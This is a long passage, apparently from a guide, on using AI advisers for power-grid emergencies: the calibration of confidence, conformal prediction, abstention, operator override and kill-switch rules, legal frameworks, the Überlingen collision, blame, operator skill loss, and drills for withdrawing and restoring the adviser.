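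Longer tasks seem harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write software fixes for 100 problems, then asked the same models to review the fixes and estimate the chance that each would work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the models to look for bugs instead reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

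Engineers can correct much of this by replacing each confidence level the model states with the success rate observed at that level. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this correction reduced the ECE from 42 points to 1, but it didn't help distinguish fixes that worked from fixes that failed. Given one of each, the model assigned the working fix a higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

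Agreement among the models was a poor guide too. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict success before any work began, all three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Part of the problem may be that the stated figure has little connection to what the model has computed internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside models that tracks their accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the signal for their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state nearly maximum confidence most of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its next words separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but commercial providers often don't make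 them available. A utility that runs a small model on its own computers for security reasons would have access to them.

None of these tests involved grid advice, and newer models have since come out, so a company has to test its own adviser. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, go further. In joint guidance with several partners, they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. An operator who follows a language model's advice only because it states 95% confidence comes close to letting the model make the decision.

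### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach. It doesn't ask a model how sure it is, but uses the model's past errors to put a limit around each new prediction. It works with any model. For the busbar split, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. They collect 500 past cases in which operators or a simulator carried out the adviser's recommendation. None of these cases may come from the adviser's training data.
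2. For each case, they subtract the predicted load on the line from the measured one. The result is the case's score. A score of 3 means that the load ended 3 points higher than predicted.
3. They sort the 500 scores from smallest to largest.
4. They choose an error rate, here 5%, and calculate (500 + 1) × 0.95 = 475.95. Rounded up, this gives 476, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score. Suppose it is 4 points.
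5. They add the threshold to each new prediction. A predicted load of 94% gets an upper limit of 98%.

If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 501. The chance that it is among the 476 smallest is 476/501, or just over 95%. That chance doesn't depend on why the adviser makes errors or how large they are. A poor adviser gets a higher threshold, and its limits will often be above 100%.

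Stricter guarantees need more cases. A late split requires 99.5%, which sets the threshold at the 499th of 500 scores, so it depends on the two worst errors in the collection. Reconnecting the tripped line requires 99.9%, for which the calculation gives the 501st of 500 scores. That score doesn't exist, so the company would need at least 999 cases.

The limit also covers only what the scores measure, which is the load on one line. It doesn't cover voltages or the loss of another line, so staying below 100% isn't enough to show that the split meets the 95% requirement.

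### When the average hides the emergencies

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) states that this is the method's only assumption about the data. The assumption is hard to meet on a power grid, where load follows the time of day and new solar parks change the flows from year to year. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) notes that such trends and links between successive measurements break exchangeability. Drawing the old cases from all the actions the adviser considered, instead of only those it recommended, would also break it, because the recommended action tends to have the most optimistic prediction.

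Even if the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. Suppose 10 of the 500 cases are emergencies, and the load stays within the limit in 6 of those 10 and in 469 of the other 490. The total is 475, or exactly 95%. The limit then holds in 95.7% of routine cases but only 60% of emergencies, which an operator could not tell from the overall figure.

Golkar and colleagues had a similar problem when they set conformal intervals for the severity of power outages using data from 2023 and tested them on 2024. The intervals should have contained 90% of the outcomes. They contained 86.1% overall, but only 58.4% in floods and 47.6% in tropical cyclones. The 2023 data had far fewer records of large outages from tropical cyclones than the 2024 data (448 compared with 1,783). Each record covers one county for six hours.

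When the researchers calculated a separate threshold for each type of weather, coverage in tropical cyclones rose to 79.2%, and the intervals became 11% wider on average. A utility couldn't have used this correction in advance, because the records that classify the weather appear only after the event. To get more cases, the researchers also added the year of data they had used to train the model. Overall coverage dropped to 79.1%, because a model makes smaller errors on data it has already seen.

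*The Cost of Coverage* (2026) compares six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. It reports that the intervals from machine-learning forecasts are often too narrow or too wide, and that conformal prediction corrects them only on average over all forecasts. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification* found that conformal prediction fixed the overall coverage of AI weather forecasts, but it only partly solved the problem for extreme temperatures and made little difference for extreme rain.

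Unlike a storm forecaster, a grid company knows at the time whether a line is out and another is overloaded, so it can keep a separate threshold for emergencies and apply it immediately. But enough cases are hard to find. Ten emergencies can support a guarantee of at most 10/11, or 91%, and a 95% limit needs at least 19. With 60 emergencies, the threshold for a 95% limit is the 58th smallest score. If that score is 5 points, the upper limit for the split is 99% instead of 98%. Most of the 60 would have to come from a simulator, which may have errors of its own.

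### Unfamiliar situations and abstention

An adviser can also decline to give a recommendation when a situation is too different from earlier cases, which is called *abstention*. The simplest method is to abstain outside a list of tested conditions, such as grid layouts and a range of loads. Software can also abstain when the present state is too far from the nearest past case, or when several models disagree too much. Marot and colleagues describe another method from the 2021 grid competition. The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions and alerted the operator only if none would relieve the overload.

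*Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) tests software that can abstain, using seven months of data from ELES, the Slovenian grid company. The software estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step. It combines the results of stored simulations with exactly the same lines in service, and abstains if there are none.

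The software could answer 73% of the cases when it had access to the whole archive, and 56% when it could use only simulations from before each case. If the company had stopped updating the archive, the software would have found a match for less than 3% of later grid states. Layouts rarely came back. Of 1,785 different layouts, 1,049 appeared only once, and half of the others appeared for the last time within about three hours of the first.

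A rule like this is likely to abstain in an emergency, because when a line trips, the new layout may not be in the archive. Cerar and colleagues suggest using these gaps to decide which simulations to run next. A company could simulate the layouts that would follow each likely outage, starting with the most heavily loaded lines.

It could also relax the rule, because some of the "new" layouts may have differed little in practice. All the lines whose status varied in the archive belonged to neighbouring grids. When Cerar and colleagues turned the rule off for samples of the data, the average error fell, but the largest error rose by 4.5% to 22%. The largest errors matter more than the average for a late split, where one bad failure does as much harm as 200 load cuts.

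On the Slovenian grid, the distance to the nearest stored case worked best as a simple measure for identifying the least reliable estimates. On a 39-bus test network, the same measure was worse than none. A company therefore has to test any such measure on its own grid before displaying it as confidence.

Abstention is worth having only if it catches enough mistakes. Suppose the adviser is right 98% of the time, abstains in 10% of cases, and the operator then cuts load. If those cases include 60% of the adviser's mistakes, the expected loss for an early split is

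0.02 × 0.40 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.26,

compared with 0.4 for following all the advice unchecked. If the adviser abstained at random, it would avoid only 10% of its mistakes and the loss would be 0.46. The abstentions have to include at least a quarter of the mistakes to be worth the extra load cuts.

The operator's options when the adviser abstains during an emergency depend mostly on when it abstains. If it abstains at minute 4, the operator can still pick a split from the approved list, run it through the simulator and start it by minute 8. If it keeps calculating until minute 9 and then abstains, only the load cut is left. The company should therefore set a deadline of minute 4 and treat a missing answer at that point as an abstention.

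An abstention leaves the operator with the same choices as before the company bought the adviser. It does not indicate that the split is dangerous or that the grid is safe. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so simulator training should include emergencies in which the adviser gives no answer.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends that operators who see a highly uncertain estimate act conservatively and trigger a safety barrier instead of waiting. This is sound advice for a possible gas leak, where an unnecessary shutdown adds no danger. On a power grid, the cautious action cuts off customers, which can make a high-voltage problem worse. The company has to decide in advance what "conservative" means for each type of emergency.

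### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as "correct N times out of 10", and the researchers had confirmed that these figures were well calibrated.

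When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see the figure chose its prediction more often than those who couldn't. At lower levels there was little difference. Showing the AI's confidence didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the cases in which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. Knowing when to doubt the AI didn't help them because they had no better prediction of their own.

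The beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues had a better result, but it didn't test the confidence figure separately from the recommendation, so the figure may not have caused that result.

The user's own confidence also seems to matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they made the right decision only about half the time. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. The surer participants were of their own answer before seeing the AI's, the less likely they were to accept the AI's answer when the two differed. The study didn't vary the confidence shown for the AI, but it gives reason to doubt that a confidence percentage would have changed the mind of the FirstEnergy operator who dismissed a correct phone report in 2003.

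None of these experiments involved grid operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that TenneT's GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability. Still, the results suggest where a confidence figure could help. If confidence is low because a switch position is doubtful, the operator can phone the substation, which the adviser can't do. But if the cause is a situation nobody has seen before, the operator may know no more than the adviser. The display should therefore give the reason for low confidence along with the number.

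### A display for the overloaded line

If the display showed only "95%", the operator would have to guess what the figure covers. The display in the table uses the emergency threshold of 5 points and assumes that 52 of the 60 emergencies it is based on came from a simulator.

| On the screen | What the operator does with it |
|---|---|
| Line after the split: 94%, upper limit 99% | Check that the limit is below 100%, and compare the 94% with the simulator's result |
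| In 58 of 60 emergencies (52 simulated), the load ended no more than 5 points above the prediction | Judge how much evidence supports the limit |
| Layout: tested. Load: within the tested range | Treat the advice as an abstention if either is untested |
| Not covered: switch positions, voltages, loss of another line | Confirm the positions by phone, and read the rest in the simulator's report |
| Start the split by minute 8. Order the load cut by minute 11 | Apply the rule set in advance |

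If the layout is untested, the screen should leave out the 94%, since people tend to use a number even when it is labelled as one not to use. It should show the reason for the abstention and keep the deadline for the load cut. An operator who sees this at minute 4 still has seven minutes to order the cut.

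## Deciding who may override the adviser or switch it off

An operator who doubts the 94% figure on the screen can refuse the busbar split and cut load instead, which resolves the present emergency. But if the figure is wrong because the adviser is faulty, its next recommendation may be just as bad. Somebody has to decide whether to keep using the adviser and, if not, when to put it back into service.

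The company must decide who may override the adviser, disable it, restore it to use and change its limits. Overriding means refusing or reversing one recommendation, while disabling means taking the adviser out of use. The limits include the actions it may recommend, the highest load it treats as safe for a line, and the conditions under which operators may follow its advice unchecked.

A change to the limits can easily go unnoticed. If an engineer raises the safe load from 100% to 105%, a split that the display would previously have marked as unsafe now looks acceptable, even though nobody on shift has overridden anything.

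### Who should hold each power

Disabling the adviser should take less evidence than restoring it. For an early split, following a healthy adviser unchecked has an expected loss of 0.4, and an operator without an adviser cuts load at a loss of 1. Suppose that a fault lowers the adviser's reliability to 80%, which raises the expected loss of following it to 0.20 × 20 = 4. If *x* is the probability that it has this fault, the operator does better without it when

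(1 − *x*) × 0.4 + *x* × 4 > 1, which is the same as *x* > 1/6.

An operator who sees a one-in-five chance of a fault should therefore disable the adviser, even though it is probably working properly. With ten overloads a year, disabling a healthy adviser for a week adds an expected loss of only about 0.12, so engineers can take their time testing it before they restore it. All of this assumes that the operator can still cut load reliably without the adviser.

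The table shows one way to divide the powers in the running example. It is a proposal, not a legal requirement.

| Power | Operator | Shift supervisor | Neighbouring control centre | Vendor | Regulator | How fast | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one recommendation | Yes, alone | Yes | No, but the operator may have to obey its instructions whatever the adviser recommends | No | No | Seconds | The advice, the action taken instead and the time; the reason, added after the emergency |
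| Disable the adviser | Yes, alone | Yes | Can ask the supervisor to do it | Can report a fault, but cannot switch it off remotely | Can order the company to do it | Under a minute in the control room; days or longer for a regulator's order | Who did it, the suspected fault, the software version and any unfinished plans |
| Restore it | No | Yes, jointly with an engineer who did not make the repair | Receives notice | Supplies the repair and its own test results | Must agree if it ordered the withdrawal | Hours to weeks | The cause, the tests, the results and both names |
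| Change its limits | No | Can tighten them at once, or approve one departure in an emergency | Must agree if the change affects its grid | Can propose a change | Must agree if the limits are part of a licence | Minutes to tighten; weeks to loosen | Old and new limits, the reasons and the approvals |

Either the operator or the supervisor can refuse the AI's advice, and neither can order the other to follow unchecked advice when the company's rule forbids it. The operator should not have to type a reason before refusing, since even 30 seconds of paperwork would take up an eighth of the time when four minutes remain for checking.

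IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer should switch off AI that comes built into other software. In a control room, the customer is better placed to do so, even though the vendor knows the software best. Only the people on shift know whether a switching plan is half finished, and anyone who broke into a vendor's remote connection could use it to switch off the adviser during an emergency.

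CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to specify in the vendor contract when they can disable or enable AI features. The agencies also want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and companies to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor. They recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person's. Otherwise, an investigator may find only the operator's name beside a switching action, with no record of the advice that led to it.

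### Which rules are binding

NERC gives the operator "the final input" in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations. White papers impose no duties, but NERC's reliability standards bind grid companies in the United States and much of Canada. NERC defines an *operating instruction* as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the grid, and excludes discussions of possible options. An adviser's recommendation therefore becomes an operating instruction only when an authorized person issues it as a command.

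Operators have much less freedom to refuse instructions from people than advice from an AI. A grid company must obey its reliability coordinator, the centre that oversees the grids of several companies, unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it can't comply, it must inform the coordinator. Suppose the coordinator orders a line back into service and the adviser predicts that this will overload a transformer. The prediction alone probably doesn't justify refusing, but the equipment exception may apply if the operator confirms the prediction with a simulation.

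A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets American nuclear plants depart from their licence conditions in an emergency when this is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that this is the lowest rank that may give approval. The plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains nearly the same rule for plants licensed under the newer Part 53.

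There is a slower procedure for cases that are not emergencies. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers unexpected situations in which obeying the licence would force an action, such as a shutdown, that has no safety benefit. The regulator can then choose not to enforce the licence condition. A senior person on shift therefore decides only when there is no time to ask the regulator.

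A grid company can copy the structure of these nuclear rules, although they don't mention AI. If the adviser recommends leaving the line at 112% for 17 minutes instead of the permitted 15, the supervisor could approve that once, with a report afterwards, and the 15-minute limit would still apply in the next emergency.

The power to refuse can belong to an automatic system instead of a person. Part 53 allows a reactor to adjust its output to demand from the grid only if something can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety. That can be a licensed operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with stricter settings than usual. Likewise, a company can set automatic limits that block some advice before an operator sees it.

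### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overriding and switching off AI, but only for systems that the act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Those people must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

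The list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a *safety component* in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Rail and air traffic have their own EU safety laws. The act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An introductory passage describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure or people but not needed for the system to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

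A vendor could argue that an advisory tool protects nothing directly, since an operator decides whether to follow its advice. The act also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work. The vendor's case is fairly strong for a planning tool whose suggestions engineers study the day before, but weak for an adviser that recommends how to stop a line from tripping. It is especially weak if the company lets operators follow the advice unchecked, because bad advice could then cause a blackout. A utility should probably treat an emergency adviser as high-risk unless its regulator tells it otherwise.

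The duties for these listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also changed other parts of the act, so a company should check the current definition of a safety component. Systems already in service when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so Article 14 may not apply for years to an adviser that enters service in early 2027.

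### Montana's law and proposals in Congress

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. The bill as introduced required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It also required them to review and test every year a plan for running the facility without the AI.

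The legislature removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. The enacted law requires a company to write a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the system, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one published by NIST, the US standards institute. A company could therefore comply without ever trying to switch the AI off. A tool that only gives advice may fall outside the section because it doesn't control anything.

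The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill from September proposes an "emergency button". According to IT Brew, both were still proposals in October. Even if the House bill passes, it will not give a control room a way to work without its adviser.

### Guidance that companies may ignore

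The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies in five other countries is voluntary but more specific about fallback than the AI Act. The agencies advise companies to set performance and safety thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, and to write down how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions, partly because the models tend to invent plausible but false data. They leave responsibility for physical safety with people.

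This still leaves some room for an adviser based on a language model, because an operator who checks the split in a simulator before approving it has made the decision. If the company's rule lets operators follow such an adviser unchecked, the model has in effect made the decision. A company that accepts the guidance should therefore let operators follow only other kinds of adviser unchecked.

NIST is planning guidance for the same companies. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a concept note that sets out topics and invites comments, so a utility can't yet test an adviser against it. The planned topics include predictable behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and *graceful degradation*, meaning that a system loses performance step by step instead of failing all at once. The profile is based on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which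 is itself under revision. The revision affects Montana, where the law refers companies to that framework.

### When pilots must follow the machine

All these rules give a person the final decision, at least in principle. Aviation has the opposite rule for collision warnings because of an accident over Überlingen in southern Germany.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended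 and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also found that the controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and that maintenance had left him without a visual collision warning or his main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

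The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots have reported the command, the controller must not try to change their flight path until the conflict is over.

Several features of TCAS justify this. It receives the other aircraft's altitude directly from that aircraft, while the controller's radar picture is some seconds old. It handles one narrow problem with a few possible commands, and there is no time to discuss them. Airlines had used it for years, and engineers had tested it in a very large number of simulated encounters.

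The two systems also coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, which works only if both crews obey. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS command and flew into the path of the Tupolev. A crew that uses its own judgement can therefore make the other crew's correct response fail. Engineers later changed the software to reverse its commands more readily when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

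AI advisers for the grid don't yet meet these conditions. They usually work from the same state estimate as the operator, so they have no better information about the switches. They choose among an enormous number of actions, and a company has far fewer independent tests to judge them by. Operators with 15 minutes available can also make a phone call, which the pilots could not do.

The advisers also don't coordinate with each other. Suppose two neighbouring companies each have an overloaded line, and each company's adviser proposes a split that pushes 80 MW onto the same connecting line. If that line has 100 MW to spare, either split is safe alone, but together they exceed the spare capacity by 60 MW. Ordering both operators to obey their advisers would make matters worse by overloading the connecting line.

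A company could make an adviser more like TCAS by restricting it to one approved busbar split, giving it its own meters, and sending every recommendation to the neighbouring control centre. The adviser would still need roughly the 598 independent cases without a failure before operators could follow its advice on a late split without checking it.

### Who gets the blame

An operator with the legal right to refuse advice may still have no way to judge it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can be blamed for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

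One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the control room's design had misled the operators. Someone using an AI adviser could be misled and blamed in the same way if the screen shows 94% because of a wrong switch position.

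Fear of blame also changes decisions. Suppose an unnecessary load cut causes the operator 1 unit of personal trouble, such as an awkward meeting, and following advice that fails causes *b* units. If the advice is right 98% of the time, following it causes 0.02 × *b* units on average, and cutting load causes 0.98. The operator is personally better off cutting load whenever *b* is above 49. Losing one's job could easily be that much worse than an awkward meeting, so operators may cut load even for an early split, where the company's rule favours following the advice.

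If the company instead excuses anyone who followed the adviser, *b* is zero, and operators have no personal reason to refuse a late split, even though the rule tells them to cut load. A fair policy protects operators who apply the company's rule, whether they follow the advice or refuse it and whatever happens afterwards. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended part of this protection, which would shield operators from liability and retaliation if they cut load under approved guidelines.

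Courts sometimes hold people other than the operator at the controls responsible for an accident. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, which ran the Zurich control centre, of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. Three of them were managers. The controller had been killed in 2004 by a man who lost his wife and children in the collision.

Penalties under NERC's standards fall on the company, not the individual operator. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states must apply the directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. But after a blackout, the vendor is likely to argue that the adviser only made a suggestion and the operator decided. A log of what the screen displayed and how long the operator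 had to check it would help a court judge that defence.

### What remains after the adviser is off

Switching off the adviser leaves the operator with the fallback action and whatever staff, skills and tools the control room still has. These can decline unnoticed while the adviser works well.

Staffing is the easiest to check. If a company reduced its shifts from three people to two because the adviser saved work, switching it off during an emergency leaves two people with three people's tasks. The company can keep the third person, reduce the load on the grid whenever the adviser is unavailable, or have somebody on call who can arrive in time, which rules out an engineer 40 minutes away if an overload lasts 15 minutes.

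Manual operation can work in small systems. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that the operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. He also notes that federal rules require American pipeline companies to rehearse manual operation. A national grid is much harder to run by hand, so for a grid company "manual" usually means using the ordinary control system and simulator without the AI.

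Other software may also depend on the adviser. If the maintenance planners use its load forecasts, they lose that data when the adviser is switched off. The company should list these connections beforehand and decide what replaces each one.

### Unfinished plans

Stopping an AI doesn't undo what it has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent has stopped. Tsipursky makes the same point in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* about tasks that an agent has queued or passed on to other agents. He proposes a drill in which a test agent carries out harmless simulated changes and an employee withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then check independently that the queued changes stopped, the agent's credentials no longer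 work and the logs captured everything.

An adviser that can't carry out actions avoids most of this, but switching it off can still leave a plan half finished. Suppose the operator has completed two of three switching steps when a colleague disables the adviser. The grid is now in a configuration that nobody intended to keep and that may be less secure than either the original or the planned one. For every approved plan with several steps, the company should decide whether it is safer to go back or to finish after each step. These instructions have to be available outside the adviser, for example in the ordinary switching software or on paper.

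After the adviser is switched off, its old advice can stay on a second operator's screen and look current. A drill should test whether the off switch removes or marks every open recommendation. Switching the adviser off is simpler if it receives a one-way copy of the data and has no access to the control system, as CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer. Operators can then disable it by stopping that feed and clearing its display.

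### Skill loss

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why a person may be least able to take over when it matters most. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets less practice but has to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal work. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on years of running it by hand, but their successors don't have that experience.

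Bainbridge also pointed out that companies often give a decision to a computer because people can't make it well or quickly enough. The operator then can't confirm in real time that the computer is right, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

The clearest recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

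The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and other changes at the centres could have contributed to the drop. Finding growths on a video image is also a different skill from choosing a switching action.

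Pilots are a closer comparison in some ways, because they also supervise automation and occasionally have to take over. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If control rooms are similar, operators will still know how to open a breaker but may be slower to work out which one to open.

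New staff may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The experiment covered a single short task, but unlike the colonoscopy study, it assigned people to groups at random.

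How much an adviser erodes operators' skills probably depends on how often they use it. Using it only for serious overloads takes away little practice because these are so rare, but using it for everyday congestion as well takes away the routine cases from which operators learn how their grid behaves. A company could keep some of those cases for people, for instance by running one shift in ten without the adviser. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible.

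### Drills, withdrawal and return

A useful drill is to remove the adviser during a simulated emergency and measure how long the operators need without it. Suppose they now take six minutes to cut load instead of four. They must then order the cut by minute 9 instead of minute 11. If they want to try a split first and still have time for the cut if the split fails, they must start the split by minute 6 instead of minute 8, which leaves two minutes for checking instead of four. Loss of manual skill therefore makes the adviser more dangerous even while it is on, because operators have less time to check its advice and recover from a mistake.

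The colonoscopy results appeared within three months, which is a reason to hold drills more than once a year. The drills should include unannounced failures, such as an adviser that freezes but keeps displaying its last recommendation. They should also take place on night shifts, when fewer colleagues are around to help.

Some triggers for withdrawing the adviser are obvious from a single event, but others require counting mistakes, because even a good adviser makes some. If engineers grade recommendations in blocks of 50, an adviser that is right 98% of the time will make four or more mistakes in about 2% of blocks, while one whose accuracy has slipped to 90% will do so in about 75%. Four mistakes in a block is therefore a reasonable trigger. But most of the 50 recommendations will be routine, so the count can miss a fault that appears only in emergencies.

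| Trigger | Response | Test before return |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate disagrees with the meters and nobody can explain why | The operator disables the adviser at once | Engineers find the cause and replay the period with corrected data |
| Four wrong recommendations in a block of 50 | The supervisor disables it the same day | 208 new simulated cases of early splits, with at most five failures |
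| An answer arrives after minute 4 | The operator treats it as an abstention; the supervisor disables the adviser if it happens again | The slowest answer in a simulator test under emergency load meets the deadline |
| The software version or a limit has changed without approval | The supervisor disables it at once | Security staff trace the change, and engineers rerun the saved cases |
| Operators need more than four minutes to cut load in a drill | The supervisor moves the deadline for splits forward | Every shift completes the drill within four minutes |

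An adviser that passes its test should return the way it was first introduced, in shadow mode and then for a few reversible actions. The pressure to skip these steps will be greatest after a costly week without it. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that one of these practices is to resume work only when the leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. Before approving the adviser's return, a utility's leaders should see its test results and the drill times of the operators who will have to manage without it if it fails again.
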